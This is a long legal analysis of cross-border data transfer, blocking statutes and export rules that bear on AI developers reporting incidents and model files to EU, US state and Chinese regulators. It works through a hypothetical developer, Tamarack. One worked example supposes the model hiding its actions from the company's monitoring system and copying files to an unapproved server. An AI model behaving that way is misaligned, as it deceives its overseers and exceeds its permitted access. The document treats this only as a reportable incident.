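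Article 44 sets the general principle of the transfer rules, that sending data abroad must not undermine the protection people have in the EU. Article 45 allows transfers to countries, or parts of their economies, whose protection the Commission has found adequate. Article 46 allows transfers with safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms the Commission has approved. Article 47 covers internal rules that bind a group of companies, and Article 49 contains exceptions for particular situations.

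Under Article 48, EU countries may recognise or enforce a foreign court's judgment or a foreign agency's decision demanding personal data only if an international agreement provides for it. This prevents a Californian official from having such a demand enforced in an Irish court. But the article applies "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer", so a company may still answer the demand if it can pass both tests in some other way. Article 48 itself provides no ground for a transfer.

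The EDPB interprets the article as covering any official request from a foreign public body, including a financial regulator or a medicines agency, whatever the body calls the request and whether or not a refusal would bring a penalty. California's law requires Tamarack to report without waiting for a request, and it is debatable whether such a standing duty counts as a "decision". This makes little practical difference because the two tests apply in either case.

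Which company has the duty matters more. California's law applies to Tamarack in San Francisco, so the data would go from the Dublin subsidiary to its parent, and then from the parent to the state. Under the guidelines, Article 48 does not cover requests to a foreign parent company. The transfer from Dublin to San Francisco still needs a legal basis and a ground for the transfer, but a company that moves data within its group every day probably has both. If the GDPR applies directly to the parent, the disclosure to the state is another transfer and needs its own ground.

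An agreement between governments would be the neatest solution. Article 46 allows transfers under a binding instrument between public authorities if it guarantees people's rights, restricts further sharing and provides for independent supervision. No such agreement appears to cover AI incident reports, and the EDPB knew of few that let companies answer foreign authorities directly. New York might have difficulty with the restriction on further sharing, because the RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass reports to other government bodies. Tamarack could also ask a state agency to sign the standard contractual clauses, but an agency would be unlikely to agree to supervision by Irish regulators.

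Federal investigators have stronger powers than the states' AI offices. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US warrant can require an American provider of communications services to hand over messages it controls, even if it stores them in Dublin. Where a mutual legal assistance treaty exists, the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2018 on derogations of Article 49 under Regulation 2016/679* (2018) advise EU companies generally to refuse direct requests and refer the foreign authority to the treaty. The United States has such agreements with the EU and Ireland. If investigators refused to use them and a US court enforced the warrant against the parent company, Tamarack might face a conflict between US and EU law over the Lyon customer's conversations. Voluntary testing by a federal agency avoids this conflict because the developer can give the agency invented prompts.

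### The exceptions in Article 49

A developer without an agreement or safeguards needs an exception, and the one for "important reasons of public interest" in Article 49(1)(d) seems to suit safety reports. EU law, or the law of the member state that governs the company, must recognise the public interest. Tamarack could point out that the AI Act requires incident reports because the EU wants to prevent large-scale harm from AI.

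The EDPB has already rejected a similar argument about terrorism. A foreign investigation does not justify a transfer merely because it serves a purpose that European law also values. EU or national law must also indicate that it allows such transfers for that purpose, for example in a spirit of reciprocal cooperation. An international agreement that the EU or its member states have joined can be evidence of this. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the EU and the United States both signed, encourages countries to exchange information about risks. But it concerns exchanges between governments, and it would be hard to infer from it that a company may send its customers' conversations to a state agency.

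Article 49(1)(e) allows transfers that are necessary for legal claims, including procedures before regulators. The EDPB accepts that a company may use it to defend itself in a foreign investigation or to seek a lower fine. The transfer must be closely linked to a specific procedure with a basis in law. Possible future proceedings are not enough, and neither is the goodwill a company might earn by cooperating. If California's attorney general accused Tamarack of hiding an incident, the company could probably use this exception to send the evidence it needed for its defence. The exception is less likely to cover an ordinary incident report, because nobody has yet accused the company of anything.

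Article 49(1)(f) permits a transfer to protect someone's life, but only if the person the data is about is physically or legally unable to consent. An unconscious patient meets this condition, but a man using Tamarack 3 to plan an attack on a Californian water plant does not, because he is able to consent even though he wouldn't. Tamarack could still warn California immediately about the target and method without naming him, and give his name to the police in his own country, who can pass it on under their own rules.

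The remaining options are narrower. Explicit consent works only if the user understands the risks of the specific transfer, and the user can withdraw it. A last-resort exception for a company's "compelling legitimate interests" might cover one unusual incident, since it applies only to transfers that are not repetitive and concern a limited number of people. The company must notify the data protection authority and the people affected.

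None of these exceptions suits routine reporting. The EDPB considers regular transfers within a stable relationship to be systematic, and even the public-interest exception must not become the norm. According to Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps*, a campaigner for "accidental" US citizens has asked the board to confirm that its limits still apply to automatic exchanges of tax data, because the wording of draft EU legislation could suggest otherwise. The quarterly summaries DIGIT receives should therefore contain no personal data, which is easy enough for a document about a company's internal risks.

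The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer under the GDPR is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion over its transfers to the United States. California's maximum for breaking its frontier AI law is $1 million per violation. Because the European fines can be so much larger, a company that considered only the fines would send California less information than it should.

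### The Data Privacy Framework

In *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023), the European Commission found American data protection adequate only for companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Personal data can flow freely to these companies. To join, a company must be under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission or the US Department of Transportation, and must promise the US Commerce Department that it will follow a set of privacy principles.

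Government offices cannot join the Framework, so it does not cover California's Office of Emergency Services, DIGIT or the Commerce Department's own AI testers. Its predecessor, Privacy Shield, had the same limit. The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020) gave US public bodies as an example of recipients that Privacy Shield did not cover.

The Framework can still help with the first transfer, from Dublin to San Francisco. For the second, a member company normally needs a contract in which the next recipient promises equivalent protection. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles* make an exception to the extent necessary to meet public interest or law enforcement requirements, including where a statute creates a conflicting obligation. Tamarack could use this exception for anything that California's law requires, but not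 for extra material that it thought the state would find helpful. The exception doesn't release the parent from the GDPR where the GDPR applies to the parent directly.

The adequacy decision examines how American authorities obtain data from companies. The European Commission noted, for example, that a regulator's subpoena must seek information relevant to a legitimate purpose and that the recipient can challenge it in court. It also relied on assurances that protections in state law enforcement investigations are at least as strong. Tamarack can rely on this analysis only to a limited extent, because a duty to report AI incidents involves no subpoena and no individual assessment.

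The Framework was still valid in early December 2026, but it has two legal problems. One is an appeal by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament. The EU's General Court dismissed his action on 3 September 2025, and he then asked the higher court to annul the adequacy decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe against the judgment*). He disputes the independence of the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance and objects to bulk data collection by US intelligence agencies. As of 19 November, he was still waiting for a ruling (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

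The other problem is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The adequacy decision had described the FTC as independent, with members whom the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and asks the Commission to withdraw it. Max Schrems, noyb's honorary chair, brought the cases in which the EU Court of Justice struck down both earlier transatlantic arrangements, and his lawyers are drafting another case.

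The EDPB has been more cautious. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, its chair, Talus (2026), asked the Commission on 31 July to assess closely whether the ruling affects the Framework. US and EU officials defend the Framework. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the Commerce Department, sees no practical change in the FTC's work, and that Louisa Klingvall of the Commission describes the matter as under "ongoing assessment". *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, by Propp and Swire, defends the separate system for complaints about surveillance.

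The officials' argument is about what the FTC does, while the campaigners question whether it is as independent as EU law requires. The campaigners seem to have the stronger case on independence, because the adequacy decision rests partly on a description of American law that is no longer true. But the GDPR lists independent supervision as one of several elements in an adequacy assessment, so the Court might not strike down the decision over its loss. More than 3,700 organisations take part in the Framework.

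If the Framework were no longer in force, Tamarack would need standard contractual clauses to move data from Dublin to San Francisco. Under these clauses, the American company must check whether a government demand is lawful, challenge it if there are good grounds, and disclose as little as it can. Little would change for California's office, since the Framework never covered it.

### Codes in place of names

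A developer can avoid many of these problems if the data it sends no longer identifies anyone. The common method is pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes and stores the key separately. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on whether the coded data still counts as personal.

The case began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced the names on some of the comments with codes and sent them to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data. The EDPS agreed with them, the General Court annulled his decision, and he appealed.

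*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports three findings from the judgment. A person's opinions inherently relate to that person, so there is no need to examine their content or effects to show this. Coded data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying people. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collecting organisation knows at the time of collection, so the agency had to tell them that Deloitte would receive their data, even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

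The case concerned Regulation 2018/1725. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the ruling is also directly relevant to private companies, because the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in identical terms.

For Tamarack, much depends on who can get the key. If the parent company in San Francisco can look up "User 7" in the Dublin database, a Californian prosecutor could order it to do so, and the code would offer little protection. If only a few employees in Dublin have access, the state would find it much harder to identify the user. The text itself must not identify the user either. Someone who asks for help with a speech as mayor of a small Slovenian town can be identified even if a code replaces their name.

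The press release on the judgment leaves open whether the transfer rules apply when the data remains personal for the Dublin subsidiary, which has the key, even if it is anonymous for the office in California. The Framework is stricter for research, since the European Commission notes that the Framework's principles cover coded research data even if the American recipient never gets the key. A careful developer would therefore use codes as a safeguard without assuming that they take the data outside the GDPR. It should also mention American authorities in its privacy notice, because the duty to inform users applies whether or not the recipient can identify them.

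### Forty conversations for California

Suppose that on 2 March Tamarack discovers a different kind of incident, in which Tamarack 3 has been hiding some of its actions from the company's monitoring system while working for customers. California's law counts this as a critical safety incident if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tamarack decides that both conditions are met, so its report is due within 15 days, by 17 March.

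The draft report contains 40 conversations in which the model hid something. Twelve come from users in the EU, and Tamarack stores them in Dublin. The other 28 come from American users. In eight of the 40, the model also copied files to a server that the user had not approved, and five of those eight come from users in the EU.

California's law requires much less than this. Its reporting system has to collect only the same four items as New York's form, the longest of which is a short, plain description. Tamarack can supply all four without personal data, so it cannot argue that the law forces it to send the European conversations, and an exception that depends on necessity would be hard to use for the raw text. Tamarack wants to include the conversations because a few sentences about a deceptive model are difficult for anyone to assess.

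Deleting the 12 European conversations would distort the evidence, though it is the quickest solution. Only three of the remaining 28 include copied files, so the worst behaviour would appear in 11 percent of conversations instead of the true 20 percent. A reader might also conclude that the problem affected only Americans.

It would be better to edit the European conversations in Dublin, before anything leaves the EU. Staff there would delete the account names, email addresses, payment details and internet addresses from all 12. They would replace each user's messages with a one-line summary, such as "the user asked the model to reorganise a sales database". They would keep the model's commands, its false entries in the monitoring log and the number of minutes between them, but remove any names from them. A colleague who did not do the editing would then try to identify the users with a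 search engine.

Suppose ten conversations pass this check. The other two fail because the events themselves could identify someone. One involves the only vet in a named village, and the other involves a lawsuit that newspapers covered. Tamarack withholds these two conversations and counts them only in the totals, with a general description of what the model did.

| Version of the report | Conversations shown | Share with copied files, as the reader sees it |
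|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 40 | 8 of 40, or 20 percent |
| European conversations deleted | 28 | 3 of 28, or 11 percent |
| European conversations edited | 38, with 2 more in the totals | 8 of 40, or 20 percent |

The edited report still shows how the model avoided the monitoring and how often it copied files. California's office cannot contact the European users, but it does not need to. The Dublin subsidiary could warn them if necessary.

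One drawback of the developer's summaries is that they leave out the users' exact wording. It can matter whether the model deceived the company on its own initiative or because a user had told it to keep quiet, and a reader who sees only a summary has to trust the developer on this point. The 28 American conversations help because they show what a typical user typed. Tamarack could also have an independent reviewer in Dublin compare the summaries with the originals and confirm in writing that they are fair. Fifteen days should be enough for 12 conversations, though not for 12,000.

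Some legal risk remains because Tamarack still has the originals and could match the ten extracts to them. After *EDPS v SRB*, it can argue that the extracts are anonymous for California's office, as long as the parent company cannot match them. A strict authority might disagree, but the extracts cover only ten routine database tasks and contain no names. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death, the 24-hour deadline would have left no time for editing, and Tamarack should have sent only the basic facts.

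### France's law on documents for foreign authorities

A French developer such as Mistral would still face limits after removing people's names. France's Law 68-678 restricts the disclosure of economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information to foreign authorities, whether or not it concerns a person. Parliament passed the law in 1968 to shield shipping companies from foreign inquiries and extended it to other industries in 1980.

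The law contains two prohibitions. Article 1 forbids giving foreign public authorities such information if this could harm France's sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order. It applies to French citizens and residents and to the managers and staff of any organisation with an office in France, wherever they disclose the information. Tamarack has no French office, but Article 1 would apply personally to a French engineer on its staff in San Francisco.

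Article 1 bis forbids anyone to request, seek or disclose information of these kinds as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, even if doing so would not harm France. Both articles are subject to treaties and international agreements, and Article 1 bis is also subject to other laws in force. Reports to the AI Office should therefore be allowed under both articles, because the EU treaties require France to give effect to the AI Act.

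It is less clear whether Article 1 bis covers a report to DIGIT. A routine incident report is meant to inform an agency and is not obviously evidence for a proceeding, but New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act and could later use the report against the company. Article 1 bis is most naturally read as covering documents that a company hands over once an investigation has started, but not a routine report. Article 1 could apply even before an investigation if the report contained something of national importance, such as an unrepaired flaw in a model that the French army uses.

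A company that receives a foreign request within the law's scope must inform the French government without delay. Since 2022, companies have done this through SISSE, the economy ministry's service for strategic information and economic security, which has one month to give its opinion on whether the law applies. For an AI incident, that opinion could arrive weeks after a report to New York or California was due. A French developer with American customers would do better to agree on a harmless report template with SISSE before an incident occurs.

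The French law carries modest penalties of up to six months in prison and an €18,000 fine for an individual, or a €90,000 fine for a company. Prosecutions have been very rare. The best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, was of a lawyer who was fined €10,000 for seeking evidence for litigation in California. Even so, a developer's managers could face a criminal record, and a developer that sells to the French state has other reasons to stay on good terms with it.

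The EU also has its own blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, which prohibits European companies from complying with certain foreign laws. Its annex lists particular US sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran, but not the American export rules on technology or any state's AI law. The statute therefore does not affect Tamarack's file.

### Article 32 of the Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has a rule similar to Article 48 for non-personal data. Its Article 32 requires providers of "data processing services" (essentially cloud companies) to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data stored in the EU if the access would conflict with EU or national law, such as trade secret protections.

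If a foreign court or agency orders a cloud provider to hand over such data, EU countries recognise the order only if it is based on an international agreement. Without one, a provider that would risk breaking European law by complying may do so only if the order is specific and the foreign legal system requires reasons and proportionality. A court in that country must also be able to review the provider's objections and take account of European legal interests in the data. The provider may ask a national authority whether these conditions are met, and must ask if it thinks the order could affect national security or defence. If the authority says no or does not answer within a month, the provider may refuse. If the provider complies, it must hand over the minimum amount of data and normally tell the customer beforehand.

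Article 32 does not stop a developer from sending its own documents abroad. If Tamarack stores its architecture description with a cloud company in Ireland, the article protects the description against an American order to that company, but Tamarack can still email the description to the US government itself.

It is harder to say whether Tamarack is itself a provider of data processing services. The definition covers services that give customers on-demand access over a network to shared, scalable computing resources, and it can include software that runs in the cloud. Businesses that use Tamarack 3 through an API send it their data and pay for the computing it does, which seems to fit the definition. Tamarack could reply that it sells answers from a model, not computing resources. The case for treating Tamarack as a provider seems stronger where customers upload files and leave them with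 the company, as many users of AI agents do.

If Article 32 applies, Tamarack would also need to check the ten edited conversations for confidential business data before sending them to California. The users can no longer be identified, but a model that reorganises a company's sales database may have printed its price list in the conversation. California's statute is not an individual order, so the conditions for orders probably do not apply. Tamarack would still have its general duty to prevent unlawful government access, and it may also have promised the customer confidentiality. It can replace the prices with invented ones without changing the record of what the model did to the monitoring log.

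## China's approval rules for data and technology sent abroad

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make many of the most widely used open-weight models, and people in Europe and the United States run them. If the AI Office or New York's DIGIT asks one of these companies about a model, the company has to check Chinese law before it answers. It may need approval because the recipient is a foreign authority, because the data is sensitive or because the technology is on an export list. Different agencies grant these approvals, and having one does not remove the need for another.

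### Approval to answer a foreign authority

The broadest restriction is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021. It bars organisations and individuals in China from providing data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. The maximum fine is 5 million yuan (about $700,000), according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021), and in serious cases the authorities can also revoke a company's business licence.

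The law defines data as any record of information, so a table of harmless test scores and a transcript of a cyberattack both count. Few of Tamarack's papers, by contrast, need a licence under American export rules.

The approval requirement also covers data that the foreign authority did not request. Two earlier drafts covered only data provided on request, but lawmakers dropped this condition from the final text, according to the law firm Global Law Office (2021). If the AI Office counts as a law enforcement authority, a company therefore needs approval to send it a Model Report under the voluntary Code of Practice, just as it would to answer a formal demand.

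Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, sets the same rule for personal information. It applies to any such information stored in China, including a French user's conversations with a chatbot. The penalties are much higher, at up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's revenue.

Neither article names the agency that gives approval or sets a deadline for its answer. A developer that has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office could still be finding out which agency to ask when that time runs out.

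### Whether the AI Office is a law enforcement authority

Neither law defines "judicial or law enforcement authorities". A developer that wanted to answer EU regulators without approval could argue that the phrase means courts, prosecutors and police. It could point to the opening of Article 36, which, in the Cyber Policy Portal's translation, requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests in accordance with relevant laws and treaties. Courts and prosecutors use such treaties to obtain evidence from abroad, but hardly any of the treaties cover a regulator that reviews safety reports. The Ministry of Justice's published guidance also concerns evidence for foreign courts and does not settle whether the approval requirement covers requests from a technology regulator.

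The Chinese wording favours a broader reading. The term *zhifa jigou* literally means a body that enforces the law, and Chinese officials routinely use it for market inspectors and tax officers as well as the police. Global Law Office reads Article 36 as covering any judicial or law enforcement agency abroad, unlike an earlier law, which applied only to criminal proceedings. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, lists the article among China's blocking statutes and mentions no exception for administrative bodies. China also insisted that its consent was required in its long dispute with the United States over audit papers, though it relied on other rules.

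The broader reading seems right when the Commission uses its powers under Article 91 or 92 of the AI Act, because it is then checking whether a company has obeyed the law and can fine it. The case is less clear for a routine Model Report, but Article 36 depends on who receives the data, and the same office receives the report.

California's Office of Emergency Services looks least like an enforcement body, since it collects the reports and leaves penalties to the attorney general. DIGIT is harder to classify because it can write reporting rules. A Chinese company could defend sending either of them a four-line incident report without approval, but its defence would be weaker if the company knew that prosecutors would read the report next.

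### Important data and personal information

A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before it exports "important data" to any recipient. Important data is data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The agency has 45 working days from accepting an application to complete the assessment, and can extend that period.

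For years companies struggled to tell which of their data was important. Provisions that the agency issued in March 2024 made this much easier by requiring a company to apply for an assessment of important data only if the responsible ministry or region has told it that the data is important or has published a notice saying so. A regulation in force since January 2025 repeats the rule. Most evaluation records therefore need no assessment, but a developer that trained a model on detailed maps or power grid data should check the notices for those industries.

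The 2024 provisions also relaxed the rules on personal information. A company that doesn't operate critical infrastructure can export non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people in a year without an assessment, a standard contract or a certificate. Sensitive information, such as health records, still needs a contract or certificate even in small amounts, and an assessment once it covers 10,000 people.

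Another exemption covers personal information that a company collected abroad, processed in China and sends back out, as long as the company adds no personal information or important data from China. A Hangzhou developer can use this exemption to return a French customer's conversations to France. But the 2024 provisions did not change Articles 36 and 41, so sending the same conversations from Hangzhou to the Commission may still need approval.

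### State secrets and unrepaired flaws

The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, protects information that government bodies have classified, including scientific and technological secrets. A developer is most likely to hold such information if it works for the army or a ministry. The law also introduced rules for "work secrets", which are unclassified matters that a state body learns of or produces in its work and whose disclosure would do some harm. For example, an unclassified memo in which a ministry asks a company to delay a release could be a work secret.

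Illegally sending state secrets abroad can lead to life imprisonment and, in the gravest cases, a death sentence. The same section of the Criminal Law also covers "intelligence", which the Supreme People's Court has interpreted as information that bears on national security or interests and is not yet public or should not become public. Information that isn't marked secret can still qualify, so a Chinese developer has more reason than an American one to ask before sending anything connected with the government.

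Separate rules, also from 2021, cover software flaws. Clifford Chance notes that the supplier of a network product must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of discovering it. People who find flaws in other companies' products may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. The ban appears in an article about publishing flaws, so a lawyer might argue that it doesn't apply to a confidential report, but few companies would want to rely on that argument if the report described a working attack on an electricity network.

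### The technology export catalogue

China also controls technology exports through a catalogue that its commerce and science ministries maintain. According to Georgetown University's CSET, which translated it as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), the catalogue bans some technologies from export outright and restricts many more. Exporters of restricted technology need a licence. Since 2020 the restricted list has included speech synthesis, AI-based interactive interfaces, and personalised recommendations based on data analysis, the technology behind TikTok's feed. These entries have little to do with a frontier model's architecture or safety tests.

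That may soon change, because on 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies related to large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The proposal, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) from the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), was open for public comment until 15 November.

| Draft entry | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code | Prohibited |
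| Large models trained on China's "core data", the most protected class of data | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted |
| Models with more than 2 trillion parameters (the number of weights) | Restricted |

Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) gives the entries on malicious code and software flaws. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) gives those on core data and agents, and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the size threshold. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed prohibitions also include the design of certain stacked AI chips.

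The ministry's spokesperson said the test for an export is whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad is therefore an export. Xie and Huang report that letting foreigners use the model through an API, a website or an app does not count as one. China's position is thus much the same as the one BIS held before June 2026, and under the draft the AI Office could test a restricted model on servers in Hangzhou without anyone exporting it.

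Officials had considered going further than the October draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that they had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes talks about a narrower plan to limit foreign downloads of weights and transfers of key training data, but not online access. The October draft is closer to the narrower plan but milder on downloads.

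It is less clear whether a confidential document for a regulator counts as a technology export. The regulations behind the catalogue define an export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a compulsory filing with the AI Office is none of these in the ordinary sense. The licensing procedure is also designed for commercial deals. The exporter applies for permission to negotiate, which can take 30 working days, and then submits a signed contract to get the licence itself, which can take another 15, but the Commission would have no contract to sign. On the other hand, the spokesperson's test is only whether the technology leaves China, and sending a detailed architecture description to Brussels would take the technology out of the country.

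Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. MOFCOM requires this for a transfer of ownership, a licence to use the technology abroad, a change to foreign ownership or control, and anything else the ministry specifies. A regulator that may only read a document receives neither ownership nor a licence, so registration probably does not apply. Companies must decide themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry also offers to answer companies' questions, so a developer that has to file a Model Report could usefully ask whether its technology is listed.

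### The Manus case

China's best-known technology-export review of an AI company concerned Meta's deal to buy Manus, a general-purpose AI agent with Chinese roots owned by the Singapore company Butterfly Effect. Manus announced in December 2025 that it was joining Meta. On 8 January, the commerce ministry said it would examine the deal under the laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the ministry's statement also mentioned data transfers.

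Manus moved its staff and technology from China to Singapore, which may have counted as exporting technology. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were assessing whether the move and the later sale had required a licence.

They never gave a public answer. On 27 April 2026 an office under China's main economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to unwind it, under the rules on foreign investment that affects national security. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of its kind in China's AI sector. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* notes that the deal had on its face taken place outside China, between an American buyer and a Singaporean seller.

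The case is therefore weak evidence of how officials would treat a safety report, but it shows that they look at where engineers built a technology, and that moving the company's registered office abroad may not remove it from their jurisdiction. In *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, Trivium China doubted that officials could easily enforce the order, since neither company was in China, and warned that uncertainty over what counts as a prohibited technology export could harm business. The registration rule of October 2026 removes part of that uncertainty by expressly covering a change to foreign control.

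### Rules against foreign jurisdiction

In April 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued rules against improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, which gave China a more direct way to stop a company from obeying a foreign regulator. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), a foreign measure is improper if it violates international law and basic norms of international relations and harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations.

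White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* says the rules are designed to work alongside China's existing blocking statutes. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) lists countermeasures, a "Malicious Entity List" and prohibition orders among the government's options. The rules also provide for damages claims. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that the first blocking order soon followed and concerned US sanctions.

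An order against the EU AI Act or the RAISE Act would create a real conflict. Beijing would struggle to justify one for a company that sells its model to European customers, since governments everywhere regulate products sold in their own markets. It would have a better argument if the developer had only posted a free model file online and someone in New York had downloaded it. No order of this kind against an AI safety law is publicly known.

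### What open weights leave out

A regulator can examine an open-weight model without the Chinese developer's help. The AI Office can download the weights, run them on its own computers and remove the safeguards to see what the model can do. The US testing centre CAISI published such an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

Testing the model reveals much less about what the company knew. To judge whether the company met its duties under the AI Act, the Commission needs to see the company's pre-release results, its reasons for releasing the model and any incidents since. These records are usually on servers in China, along with the training data. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law has no exception for records about a publicly available model.

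The draft catalogue excludes technology that is already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers, and DeepSeek has published unusually detailed papers on its designs. The exclusion does not cover unpublished methods, even those used to build a model that anyone can download.

In future, a company that wants to release restricted technology as open source would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says it will issue almost as soon as the company applies. Automatic licences would also cover participation in international standard-setting and some joint research. The ministry did not mention confidential disclosure to a foreign regulator. If such a disclosure counts as an export, a developer could find it easier to publish a new architecture than to show it privately to the AI Office.

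So far Beijing has let open releases continue. In October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the leadership wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

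### Dealings with European regulators

Little is publicly known about how Chinese developers deal with the AI Office. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice in August 2025.

Their contacts with other European authorities, especially DeepSeek's, are better documented. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) counts investigations of DeepSeek in 13 jurisdictions and notes that people could still download its model weights after the Italian ban. DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which closed a case in January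 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings about false answers.

In the first Italian case, DeepSeek argued that EU law did not apply to it, but did not claim that Chinese law stopped it from answering. That defence has little chance of succeeding under the AI Act, which covers foreign developers that place a model on the EU market. CEPS notes that these developers must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, and that the open-source exemption does not apply to the most capable models.

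The representative could also help with the Chinese rules. It must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for the AI Office for ten years. The developer sends this copy to a private company or a subsidiary, so the export rules apply to the transfer, but Article 36, as worded, does not. When the AI Office later asks for the documentation, the representative provides a copy stored in Europe. Chinese officials might call this evasion, particularly if the developer sent the documentation only after a request arrived. The developer would have a much better argument against that charge if it sent the documentation before release, as the AI Act requires, and told the ministry the representative's purpose.

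### Foreign developers with staff or data in China

Jones Day's *China’s New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) explains that Article 36 also applies to multinational companies in China. Suppose the American version of Tamarack employs thirty testers in Shanghai, who test Tamarack 3 in Chinese and save the transcripts on a local server.

Tamarack's Shanghai office can normally send these transcripts to the parent company. They contain no personal information if the testers invent their prompts, and nobody has notified the company that they are important data. Article 36 does not cover the transfer because the parent company is not an authority. If the Shanghai office sent them directly to regulators in Brussels, it might need approval.

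Once the transcripts are in San Francisco, the parent can include that copy in its Model Report without taking anything from the Shanghai server. This is safest if the parent routinely copies all test records to San Francisco every week. If it started only after the AI Office asked for them, Chinese officials could treat the copying as an indirect transfer to the AI Office, and they could act against the staff in Shanghai. The testers could also log in to a server in California and store nothing in China, although American export rules limit what Tamarack may show them.

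The technology rules depend on where technology comes from and where it goes, with no exemption for American owners. If the Shanghai team built an AI tool for finding software flaws, and the tool met the draft's technical thresholds, Tamarack would have to register before transferring the rights to San Francisco. Under the revised catalogue, Tamarack would probably need a licence.

### The file in Hangzhou

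Suppose Tamarack is headquartered in Hangzhou and published the weights of Tamarack 3 last summer. The company stores the rest of the file in China, except for the Lyon customer's conversations, which are in Dublin. A Chinese ministry, rather than an American agency, helped design the hacking evaluation. The table assumes the AI Office counts as a law enforcement authority.

| Item | Does Tamarack need Chinese approval to give it to the Commission? | Settled or arguable |
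|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights and source code | No for the weights, which are public. Yes for unpublished code | Mostly settled for the weights |
| 2. Login for testers | No, on the commerce ministry's account of the draft | Fairly safe |
| 3. Architecture description | Yes for the unpublished parts, and perhaps an export licence too | The licence is arguable |
| 4. Evaluation results and transcripts | Yes. The ministry's questions may be secret, and the rules on software flaws may bar the substation transcript | Arguable for the transcript |
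| 5. Security description | Yes. It may also be important data if an official notice covers it | Arguable |
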